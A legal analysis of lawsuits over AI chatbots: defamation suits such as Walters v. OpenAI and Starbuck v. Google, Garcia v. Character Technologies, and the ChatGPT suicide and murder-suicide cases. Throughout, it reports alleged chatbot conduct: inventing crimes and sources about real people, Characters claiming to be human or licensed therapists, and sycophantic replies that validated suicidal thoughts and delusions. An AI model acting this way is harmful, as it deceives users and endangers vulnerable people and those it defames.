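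Negligence would not have been enough for Walters anyway, because Cason held that he was a public figure. His radio programme had an audience of 1.2 million for each 15-minute segment. Walters objected that there had been no public controversy about embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT invented one, but Cason still treated him as a public figure for the embezzlement story. The objection is a serious one for less famous people, since a developer should not gain extra protection because its model made up a newsworthy scandal.

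Walters needed clear and convincing evidence of actual malice, which meant showing at least that OpenAI was aware the statement was probably false. His most interesting argument was that OpenAI's constant warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong showed that the company knew it was spreading falsehoods and did so anyway. He compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says a story may not be true and then tells it. He also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anyone else on Earth.

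Actual malice, however, depends on what the defendant knew or suspected about the particular statement. If 2 percent of a model's factual claims about people are false and millions of people use it, its developer can be certain that it will defame somebody and still have good reason to think that any given claim is true. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this answer would probably be false. Treating general knowledge of errors as actual malice would also punish companies for warning their users, and some would respond by warning them less.

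A narrower version of the argument could work for types of request that produce mostly false answers, because a developer that has measured this has reason to think the next answer will probably be false. Musser and colleagues cite a study that found fabricated citations in 55 percent of GPT-3.5's outputs and 18 percent of GPT-4's. A model that summarises a document it cannot open will be right only by luck or by guessing from the link. If Walters had shown that OpenAI's engineers knew GPT-3.5 often summarised documents it could not open, he would have had a much stronger case for recklessness than he could make from a general warning.

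### No loss to compensate

The third ground was damages. Walters testified that he had not been harmed and was not claiming harm. In messages to friends, he had celebrated the "massive publicity" the lawsuit brought him. He asked instead for presumed damages, because ChatGPT had accused him of a crime. Cason held that his testimony defeated any presumption. She added that presumed and punitive damages would both require actual malice, because the allegation concerned a matter of public interest.

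Punitive damages also failed because Georgia law requires the plaintiff to ask for a retraction first, and Walters had not done so. He argued that asking would have been futile, since Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI could hardly retract a sentence from a finished chat.

Two of Cason's three grounds depended on who read ChatGPT's answer. If one of Walters's sponsors had received the same answer, believed it and withdrawn, a court could have found both a defamatory meaning and a real loss. Walters would still have lost on fault, because he needed evidence that people at OpenAI knew about this falsehood while the model was still producing it. A retraction request could have told them about it, but as far as he knew, ChatGPT never repeated the accusation.

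### What Starbuck told Google

Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, says he complained to Google repeatedly. He sued Meta in Delaware in April 2025 because its AI had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The two sides settled that August, before any ruling on the claim. They did not disclose the financial terms, but Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. He sued Google two months later.

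Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, took the following facts from Starbuck's complaint. In December 2023, Starbuck discovered that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. He posted again on 22 February 2024, tagging a senior director in Google's AI division, who then began following his account. Two days later, the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had handed in her resignation.

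By then Google had merged Bard into its newer chatbot, Gemini. The complaint is vague about the next year and a half. On 31 July and 12 August 2025 Starbuck sent letters that reached Google's legal department.

He is suing over 22 outputs that Google's AI tools allegedly produced after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Nine accuse him of sexual assault or other sexual misconduct, in some cases against a minor, and four place him at the Capitol riot. Others accuse him of stalking a former wife who does not exist, falsely claiming military service, and shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck says the chatbots invented all of it, including the sources they cited. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

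### Publication, on the chatbot's word

Google made three arguments: Starbuck had identified no one else who received these outputs, the complaint did not support actual malice, and it did not allege proper damages. Adams rejected them all and denied the motion in full. Google had not asked her to decide whether AI output can be defamatory. It assumed in its brief that it can, for the purposes of this motion, and she took no position. Google also did not rely on Section 230 in the motion. It may still raise both defences later in the case.

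Starbuck's evidence of publication to a mass audience is that Google's own AI told him it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users. Google replied that he could not call the chatbot a habitual liar and then rely on its output. Adams thought it possible that the system tracked its users and had reported the number correctly. Delaware courts ask only whether recovery is "reasonably conceivable", a lower bar than the plausibility that federal courts require.

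The number is almost worthless as evidence without something to support it. A chatbot normally has no access to a log of what it has told other people, and an exact seven-digit figure is the kind of detail a language model invents. Even a correct figure would cover everyone who had received some falsehood about Starbuck, not necessarily one of these 22. Adams drew the missing inference in his favour, as she had to at this stage, but a jury would not have to.

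The complaint also mentions Starbuck's children and colleagues, and two strangers who approached him in 2025. One asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other believed he had been at the riot. Adams held that Starbuck did not have to name them yet, though Starbuck's lawyer conceded that they would have to testify eventually. Google's records could help him far more than the number the chatbot gave, if they include its answers to people who asked about him. If they show that only Starbuck and people working for him saw most of the 22 outputs, much of the case will fail for lack of publication.

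Google also relied on *Walters*, but Adams found it little help. Delaware law does not require proof that the recipient believed the statement, so half of Cason's reasoning, about Riehl, would not apply there. The other half, about a reasonable reader, rested on facts that came out in discovery. Google's disclaimers were not part of the complaint, and Adams refused to assume which warnings Google had shown to which users. A developer may therefore have to go through discovery before it can benefit from its disclaimers.

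Adams found the question of damages easier. Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, applies and does not presume damage to reputation. Adams did not have to decide which state's law applies, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as an injury. Starbuck alleged that he had already received death threats and feared that someone who believed the accusations would attack his family.

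### Notice followed by repetition

Starbuck's first argument for actual malice also came from the chatbot, which allegedly produced statements that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people whose politics its executives dislike. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, highlights this theory as "sensational", a word Adams also used. She declined to rule out that the system could inspect its own design and report on it accurately. That is very generous to Starbuck, because models readily produce confessions to match a leading question, and Google says that happened here.

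Starbuck's complaints to Google are a better basis for showing fault. A newspaper prints an article once, so a later complaint is little evidence of what the editors knew when they printed it. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and each answer is arguably a new publication, so a complaint about one answer can arrive before the next is published. If the right people read the complaint, can see that the accusation is false and have a practical way to stop it, their failure to act starts to look like reckless disregard for the truth. This argument avoids the weakness in Walters's because it relies on Google's knowledge of a particular claim about a particular person.

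Adams said the two letters would support Starbuck if they had identified the same accusations, reached the people responsible for Google's AI outputs, and led to no correction although one was possible. But she did not have the letters, so she did not know whether they had. They predate all 22 outputs, so they could have warned of those accusations only if the chatbots had already made them. That seems most likely for the accusation about the Capitol riot, which came up four times and which Meta's AI had also invented. It is much less likely for the accusation about the shooting, which appears once, two months after the second letter. Starbuck may have a strong case on a few of the outputs and a weak one on the rest.

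A complaint does not prove that a statement is false, because guilty people also deny accusations. American courts have long held that a subject's denial alone does not establish actual malice. A useful notice would quote the output, explain why it is wrong and attach evidence a lawyer can check quickly, such as a clean court record. Accusations that cite nonexistent sources should be easier to disprove than most.

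The strongest objection rests on the rule that a plaintiff suing a company must show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. OpenAI argued in *Walters* that no employee knew of the output before Riehl saw it, and that no one could review every answer before users did. Taken literally, this argument would make actual malice impossible to prove against any fully automated system. Walters complained that a company could then release a machine that defames people and escape liability because no person was involved.

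Google also argued that its legal department does not write Gemini's answers. Adams replied that many people build and manage such a system, and that she could not assume the lawyers had no part in policing it. Her answer leaves open the harder question of how to connect employees' knowledge to a particular output. Notice shows that they knew a falsehood could recur, but they still could not know which user would receive it or in what words. Courts would have to treat the decision to keep answering questions about Starbuck as the act of publication. That would be a modest extension of the law if the model repeats the accusation identified in the letter. If the model produces a new accusation, employees knew only that it was unreliable about him, which is closer to negligence.

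James Keene's suit against Google in a federal court in Illinois may test the simpler situation. Keene is a former FBI operative whose attempt to draw a confession from a suspected serial killer inspired the television series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that Google said in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence, and later added that it was for murdering three women. He says he complained twice that month, and that Google privately apologised for an unexplained error. According to Keene, an AI Overview again stated on 15 June 2026 that he was serving life without parole.

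In September 2026 the judge refused to dismiss part of the case and treated the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed fact. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. Like Starbuck, he must prove actual malice. His evidence of notice looks better than Starbuck's on the life sentence, because the same falsehood allegedly returned a year after Google had apologised for it. His earlier complaints will help him less with newer statements that make different claims, such as the description of him as a former drug "kingpin".

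### A business that says it lost contracts

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer whose legal name is LTL LED, sued Google in March 2025. It alleges that people who searched for it saw AI Overviews claiming that the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. The company says customers cancelled contracts because of the overviews, and it is seeking more than $100 million. Google moved the case to federal court, and the two sides were still arguing in 2025 over whether it belonged there, so no court ruled that year on whether the overviews were defamatory.

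If the allegations are true, Wolf River can avoid most of what defeated Walters. A customer who cancels a contract and explains why can provide evidence that someone other than the plaintiff read the statement and took it as fact, and that it cost the company money. Google would probably respond that some of those customers left over prices, financing or second thoughts, so Wolf River would need testimony or messages that tie each cancellation to the overview. An estimate of lost sales for a whole year would be much easier to attack.

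The standard of fault may also change. A local installer has a good argument that it is a private plaintiff, because selling solar panels is not joining a public debate. It would then have to prove only negligence to recover its actual losses, even though nobody at Google knew what the overview would contain.

Wolf River would still need the kind of evidence about careful practice that Walters did not provide. It alleges that the pages linked in the overview did not support the accusation. The Munich court thought Google could check its overviews against the pages they link to. An expert for Wolf River could test whether such a check was practical at the time, how many false accusations it would have caught, and how many accurate answers it would have blocked.

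## Garcia v. Character Technologies: chatbots as products and as speech

Megan Garcia sued over months of conversation between her 14-year-old son and a chatbot's fictional characters. Defamation law, which Walters and Starbuck had used to sue over false statements about themselves, did not apply, so her lawyers argued that the companies behind the chatbot had sold a dangerous product to children. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando dismissed one of her claims and allowed the rest to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided whether the allegations were true.

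### What Garcia alleged

Character.AI is an app on which users chat with "Characters" that imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals. The facts in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) are allegations, because Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida was ruling on a motion to dismiss.

Sewell Setzer III began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for children 12 and over. He talked mostly to Characters based on the TV series *Game of Thrones*, and some of the exchanges were romantic or sexual. Within a couple of months he was addicted to the app. He became withdrawn and quit his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged messages with the Character he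 was most attached to, and died by suicide.

In October 2024 Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Character Technologies made the app, and its founders had worked at Google, left, and later returned.

### Defects in the app and ideas in the app

Florida's Supreme Court has adopted a strict product liability rule that does not define "product" and gives only tangible examples, such as a car and a chair. Character Technologies said that its app was a service. Conway started from much the same principle as the judges in the mushroom case, that ideas and words are generally not products. She cited a Connecticut ruling against a mother who blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son. The mother's product claim failed because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas.

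She then turned to cases about what software does. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida judge held on summary judgment that a ride-hailing app was a product. The plaintiff said the app had distracted a driver, who then hit him. In *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), a federal magistrate judge recommended letting product claims proceed over a dating app's lack of age detection and its display of the nearest users first. Neither is strong authority, because *Brookes* came from a state trial court and the parties in *Grindr* ended the case before the district judge had adopted the recommendation.

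Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Conway classed as design the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the programming of Characters with human mannerisms. She classed the sexual messages and the remarks about suicide as content. According to the complaint, the mannerisms included stuttering, writing "Uhm", and displaying an ellipsis as if typing. In testimony to the US Senate that September, Garcia (2025) also blamed a memory feature that, in her account, builds up a psychiatric profile of a child.

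The content remained relevant, however, because Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations would not have been possible without the alleged defects. That is fairly convincing for the missing age check, since a check might have kept a 14-year-old off the app. It is much less convincing for the missing report button, because by the complaint's own account Sewell was in love with the Character, and he seems unlikely to have reported it. At trial Garcia would have needed to explain separately how each design choice caused the harm.

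McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) compare *Garcia* to a 2023 decision in the social media addiction litigation, which also let product claims over a platform's functions proceed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, treats Conway's order as extending the same reasoning to generative AI. The cases are less alike than that suggests. On a social network, other users write the posts and the company designs the feed, so a court can at least tell who is responsible for each. At Character.AI, a single model shaped by the same training produced both the stutter and the message.

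Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction "completely nonsensical". He argues that designing an app is itself expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also argues that a lack of age checks can never be a defect, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them online. That last claim was too broad when he made it, and it has been weaker since June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify ages. A general-purpose chat app is a different case, but the ruling shows that the government can require age checks on some websites.

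### The duty of care and the other claims

Florida law does not usually hold anyone responsible for failing to prevent another person's suicide. The main exception covers those who have taken custody of the person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of Sewell but argued that the company's control over its app was enough. Conway noted that Garcia cited no authority for this.

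But Florida also recognises a duty whenever an activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others that the defendant can control. Garcia had alleged at length that the defendants knew their technology could harm people. Conway therefore found that by releasing the app they took on a duty to reduce the risk or take precautions against it. The holding is broad because it doesn't depend on a relationship with a particular user. Almost any developer that knows its chatbot can cause serious harm would owe the same duty, and the main dispute would be over what reasonable care required and whether its absence caused the harm.

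The rest of the order is thinner:

- **Failure to warn.** Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers. The defendants objected that she had not alleged any habit of reading warnings, and Conway knew of no authority requiring her to. It remained unclear how a warning inside the app would have reached a parent who didn't use it.
- **Negligence per se.** This doctrine treats the breach of a safety statute as negligence. Garcia relied on a Florida law against simulating sexual acts live online for a child under 16. Neither side had properly argued whether text messages could count, so Conway let the claim continue.
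- **Deceptive practices.** Garcia alleged that Characters insisted they were real people, and that some claimed to be mental health professionals. She had alleged that Sewell believed the Characters were real, which was enough. She had not specifically alleged that he believed the "therapist" held a licence.
- **Unjust enrichment.** The defendants had received Sewell's subscription fees and personal data. Conway was not ready to say that access to the app was adequate payment for the data. Goldman objects that almost every business keeps customer data and uses it to win repeat custom, and that courts don't normally ask whether a bargain was a fair one.
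- **Intentional infliction of emotional distress.** Conway dismissed this claim without permission to amend. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact, and the conduct had to target Garcia herself or take place in her presence.

### Google and the founders

Google did not make or distribute the app, and it argued that it could not be liable as an investor and cloud provider. Conway accepted two theories of liability against Google.

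Under the first theory, the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective, or if the maker substantially participates in building it into a product and thereby makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that Shazeer and De Freitas first built the underlying model at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have run without Google's specialised chips. But Conway cautioned that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had already made public.

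Goldman fears that the ruling could make any company that licenses a language model strictly liable for whatever others build with it. The requirement of substantial participation gives some protection against that. But the defect Conway identified was the model's humanlike manner, which almost any chatbot model can produce. A plaintiff could call that manner a defect in the component itself, and the supplier's participation would then not matter.

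The second theory was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial assistance. The evidence of Google's knowledge goes back to 2021. Google had refused to release LaMDA, the founders' earlier chatbot model, citing its safety policies, and its own researchers had warned that people would read too much into a model's text. As assistance, Conway cited the cloud services that Google had allegedly tailored to Character Technologies. She contrasted them with Twitter's services to terrorists, which the Supreme Court found in 2023 were too generic to count as substantial assistance. Google might have answered the knowledge allegation with evidence that the problem had since been fixed, but Conway could not consider such evidence at that stage.

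Neither theory makes a company liable just for investing. Google had held a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares, but Conway's reasoning rests on technology and computing power. Google's $2.7 billion licensing deal, the best-known transaction, came in August 2024, so it could not have contributed to a death in February of that year.

The founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them, and Garcia conceded that the ordinary grounds for jurisdiction did not apply. She relied on an exception for shareholders who dominate a company so completely that it has no real separate existence, and who use it for an improper purpose. Her complaint never used the term for this, "alter ego", but it alleged that the two men had personally written much of the model's code, had founded the company to get round Google's safety rules, and had then returned to Google, leaving "a shell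 of a company". Conway denied their motion but let them file it again after 90 days, once Garcia had gathered evidence on the point. She decided only that Garcia could look for proof that the exception applied. The theory is most valuable to plaintiffs when the company can't pay, and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

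### Whether a Character's words are speech

The defendants' main defence relied on their users' First Amendment right to receive the Characters' words, rather than any right of their own to publish them. Litigants can't usually assert other people's rights, but Conway allowed it. She compared Character Technologies to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers.

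The defendants still had to show that the output was speech. They compared Characters to the figures that players talk to in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected since 2011. Conway thought they had asserted the likeness without explaining it. She wrote that games earned protection because they communicate ideas, and that the defendants had failed to say why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She found a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) more helpful. Barrett had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that Character.AI's output is speech "at this stage".

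Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project present this as a rejection of the First Amendment defence, while Bloomberg Government called it a "punt". Both descriptions are fair, since the defence failed for the time being, but Conway did not hold that the output is unprotected and could have changed her mind at summary judgment.

Conway's critics mostly attack a stronger holding that she avoided, that chatbot output is not speech. Goldman says that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and that the only sensible question for a court is who is speaking. In a proposed brief, FIRE (2025), a free-speech organisation, argued that the developer speaks through its choice of training material and feedback, and the user through the prompts. It relied on a 1995 ruling that the organisers of a parade express themselves by choosing who marches in it. Calvert, writing for AEI, a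 think tank, objects to Conway's use of Barrett's opinion because it concerned the removal of other people's posts, whereas a chatbot composes new words.

FIRE also cited decades of rulings that refused to hold media companies liable for how audiences reacted to their content. In *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), a Florida federal court rejected a claim that broadcasters had a duty to protect a boy from becoming addicted to television violence. A Texas court reasoned in 1997 that making record companies police their music would leave only the blandest songs. In April 2025, a month before Conway's order, an Illinois federal court applied similar reasoning to a claim that the gaming platform Roblox was addictive, but Conway did not discuss that ruling.

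These cases are less similar to *Garcia* than they seem. CBS broadcast the same programme to everyone and could not see how any one viewer was reacting. Character.AI received each of Sewell's messages and generated a reply to it, so it had far more opportunity to notice that something was wrong. This difference is a good reason to expect more care from a chatbot company than from a broadcaster, but it does not justify denying that the replies were speech.

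The best reply to the critics is that a novelist chooses the cruel line she writes for a character, but no one at Character Technologies chose or even read what the Daenerys Character told Sewell. midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk* recounts that Garcia's lawyers pointed to *Miles v. City Council of Augusta*. In that 1983 case, an appeals court remarked that a talking cat had no right to free speech because it was not a person. Conway cited it for the same point about chatbots, although FIRE and Goldman both note that no one had claimed rights for the chatbot itself.

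The lack of a human speaker weakens a developer's claim to be expressing itself through a chatbot, since making general choices about training is very different from intending a particular sentence. It weakens the defendants' argument less, because they relied on users' right to receive speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on mail from foreign propagandists because it violated the rights of the Americans who would receive it, without considering the senders' rights.

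FIRE's warnings about consequences are persuasive too. If output were not speech, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. Defamation suits like Starbuck's could also fail, because a plaintiff has to prove a false statement. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that protecting AI output is better than letting the government decide what answers a model may give. But calling the output speech would not have ended Garcia's case. The First Amendment allows liability for much misleading advertising, and courts would still have had to decide how much a missing age check has to do with any message.

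### A bot that claims to be human

The complaint alleged that many Characters said they were real people when users asked. Conway's division between design and content does not clearly place those answers in either category.

A Character's answer looks like content because it is a sentence with a meaning, and Goldman treats it that way. But the same fault can also be described as a design choice, because the company trained the model and could have displayed a permanent notice or made Characters step out of their role when a user seriously asks.

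A practical test for a product defect is whether someone can describe it without knowing what any message means. The missing age check passes easily, as does the typing ellipsis, which misleads users whatever text follows it. The chatbot's claim to be human fails, because only its meaning makes it a problem and the obvious fix is a rule about what the model may say. Under this test, Garcia could sue under product law over the missing notice that the chatbot was not human, but not over its claim to be human, though both concern the same deception. A careful lawyer will plead the missing notice, so the distinction will make little practical difference.

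Consumer law handles the example better. A false answer about whether the customer is talking to a machine resembles a false label, and courts have long allowed liability for false labels without asking whether a label is a product. Conway took roughly this approach under Florida's deceptive practices statute. Context still complicates the claim, because a user who opens a chat with a dragon-riding queen has asked for fiction, and "I am real" may be part of the story, while a user who asks a "licensed therapist" the same question probably wants to know. Deciding whether a 14-year-old can tell the two situations apart requires evidence.

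Users can also write their own Characters. If a user instructs a Character to deny being an AI, the company could argue that the user supplied the falsehood and try to invoke Section 230, which Conway's order does not discuss. Garcia anticipated part of this argument in her complaint, alleging that custom Characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data.

### No appeal, then a settlement

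Character Technologies and Google asked Conway for permission to appeal immediately. Federal law allows this when a case depends on a debatable question of law and an early answer could end the litigation sooner. FIRE supported the request because it wanted a higher court to rule before Conway's reasoning became the default, as it says happened with the first appeal ruling on Section 230 in 1997. The digital rights organisations CDT and EFF also supported an appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), as did the industry groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress in theirs (2025). Conway refused to accept four such briefs, finding them unhelpful on whether to allow an appeal, according to Mealey's *Judge Won’t Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). Garcia's side argued that the speech question might be important and controversial, but that resolving it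 would do little to move the case forward.

Conway denied the request on 15 July 2025. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports her reasons, which were that the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals court would have to analyse the factual allegations as well as the law. The first reason contradicts FIRE's view that the speech question could decide the whole case. The second makes sense if the speech question depends on how much the developer shapes a model's replies, which discovery could have shown.

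On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court in a filing, quoted by Dawn, that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle". Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that it covered Character.AI, both founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other families' cases. They did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

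The case settled before any ruling on whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. The appeals court for Florida also never reviewed Conway's treatment of speech or her theory that a technology supplier can share liability for a customer's chatbot. Other plaintiffs can still cite her order, but in October 2026, in suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argued in a Florida federal court that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

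## The ChatGPT lawsuits: suicide, violence and proof of cause

The question of cause that Garcia's settlement left open has come up again in a much larger group of suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT. These suits began in August 2025 and involve suicides, delusions, a murder and two mass shootings. As of early December 2026, no court was known to have ruled on the merits of any of them, so the plaintiffs' accounts of how ChatGPT affected its users are still allegations.

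### Twelve cases before one judge

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), describes the case as the first wrongful death suit against the company. The Raines allege that over months of conversation OpenAI's GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation.

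Seven more suits followed in November. Fortune (2025) reported that they concerned six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

The November plaintiffs asked the California courts to coordinate their cases with the Raines'. Coordination puts similar suits from different counties before one judge, though each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request, and the group became the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases. The written order, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), came a day later and lists 12. Murphy left out a thirteenth,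 brought by Taylor Rose Knowlton, because he had received no proof that her lawyers had given proper notice.

OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and First County Bank, which is suing over the murder, opposed it. They may have feared delay, and the order did pause every case, including any further argument over whether the complaints were legally sufficient, until a new judge took over. The group has kept growing, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four suits filed on 14 October 2026 that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join it. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described the families as learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

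### Whether the death would have happened anyway

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, and said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

California's substantial-factor test is fairly favorable to plaintiffs because a cause doesn't have to be the only one or even the main one. But conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The November plaintiffs put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 700 million. At the worldwide rate of about nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, roughly 60,000 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A death after heavy ChatGPT use is therefore weak evidence by itself that the chatbot was a cause.

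The families have better evidence than most plaintiffs who have blamed a medium for a death. Parents who sued over a television programme or a record could only guess at how it had affected their child. A chat log contains each message, the reply, and what the user wrote next. If a user's plans become firmer after the replies, and he stops mentioning people he had meant to talk to, a jury can follow the change. But the log can't show what he would have done without a chatbot, and OpenAI will point to every crisis line referral in it.

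One of the October suits, over the suicide of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, seems designed to meet this difficulty. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his suicide. If the evidence supports this account, it removes the most obvious alternative explanation. The Raines, by contrast, must address the earlier suicidal thoughts that OpenAI attributes to Adam. Such a history doesn't defeat their claim, since a defendant who makes an existing condition worse is liable for the worsening, but it gives jurors a reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused his death.

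### Memory, flattery and long conversations

The plaintiffs mostly blame ChatGPT's features, not individual answers. Their petition to the Superior Court of California lists humanlike mannerisms, flattery, constant availability, a tendency to prolong conversations, and a memory that stores intimate details. On their theory, these features reinforce one another: ChatGPT remembers what a user confided in earlier conversations and, because it tends to agree, confirms the user's worst interpretation of it. After enough hours, the user may no longer be hearing from anyone who would disagree. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which helps the plaintiffs on both causation and knowledge.

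Focusing on features also makes ChatGPT look more like a product, as it did for the app in Garcia's case. But OpenAI's filings call it "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The article treats identifying a feasible safer design as a harder problem. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who wrote that developers do not know precisely why a generative model chooses certain words. A plaintiff therefore can't point to a line of code that produced the harmful reply.

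I think this objection is much weaker for memory and conversation length, because engineers can switch memory off and cap the length. An expert could rerun the last part of a conversation many times with memory on, then with memory off, and count the harmful replies. If the count fell from 40 in 100 to 3 in 100, that would be good evidence that memory contributed to the reply, although the family would still have to connect the reply to the death. The method works less well for a user's whole history with the chatbot, because a user who had received different answers in March would have written different messages in April.

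### When a user's own act breaks the chain

Even if ChatGPT contributed to a death, OpenAI can argue that the user's decision was a new and independent cause. Courts traditionally treated suicide this way. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court reasoned that a negligent defendant is not liable if the person who died understood the act and could have refrained from it, but can be liable if the negligence produced an impulse the person could not control. The court was stricter with defendants who had intended to cause serious mental distress.

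The allegations about dependency and delusion therefore describe the defect and also support an argument that the user was no longer acting freely. The *Tate* rule may help explain why the November plaintiffs alleged assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter alongside negligence, since deliberate encouragement would bring their cases closer to the stricter rule. But the plaintiffs would have to attribute that intent to people at OpenAI, and Walters had much the same difficulty with actual malice.

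The plaintiffs' simpler reply is that an intervening act usually doesn't excuse a defendant if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who ignores a broken lock can't avoid liability by blaming the burglar. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, so it can hardly argue that suicide among its users is unforeseeable.

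But foreseeing a death does not always create a duty to prevent it. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI could compare itself to the pastors in response to claims that it failed to help, but the comparison does not cover the Raines' further claim that ChatGPT made their son's condition worse.

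OpenAI's other defence is that Adam misused ChatGPT by breaking its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's permission and forbade users to bypass its safeguards. Misuse defeats a product claim only if the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and it is surely easy to foresee that teenagers will ignore terms of use. A jury might still reduce the damages under comparative fault, but it would have to assign part of the blame to a 16-year-old in a mental health crisis.

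### One conversation, two deaths

On 5 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut, and then himself. Both estates sued OpenAI that December. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court, and its case is now part of JCCP 5431. Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court. Both estates allege that over hundreds of hours GPT-4o confirmed Soelberg's paranoid belief that people close to him, including his mother, were spying on him and wanted him dead.

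OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because it was so similar to the state case. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, so both suits can proceed at once. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that a federal court may defer to a parallel state case only in exceptional circumstances, and that Seeborg thought OpenAI had repeatedly misstated this rule. He did not consider whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

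His reasons are still useful because they explain how the two claims differ. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he wrote that encouraging delusions in a way that caused the mother's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with encouraging them in a way that caused the son's suicide. The failure-to-warn claims might also differ, because they depend on which risks OpenAI knew or should have known about. It could have known that its model endangered suicidal users without knowing that it endangered their relatives.

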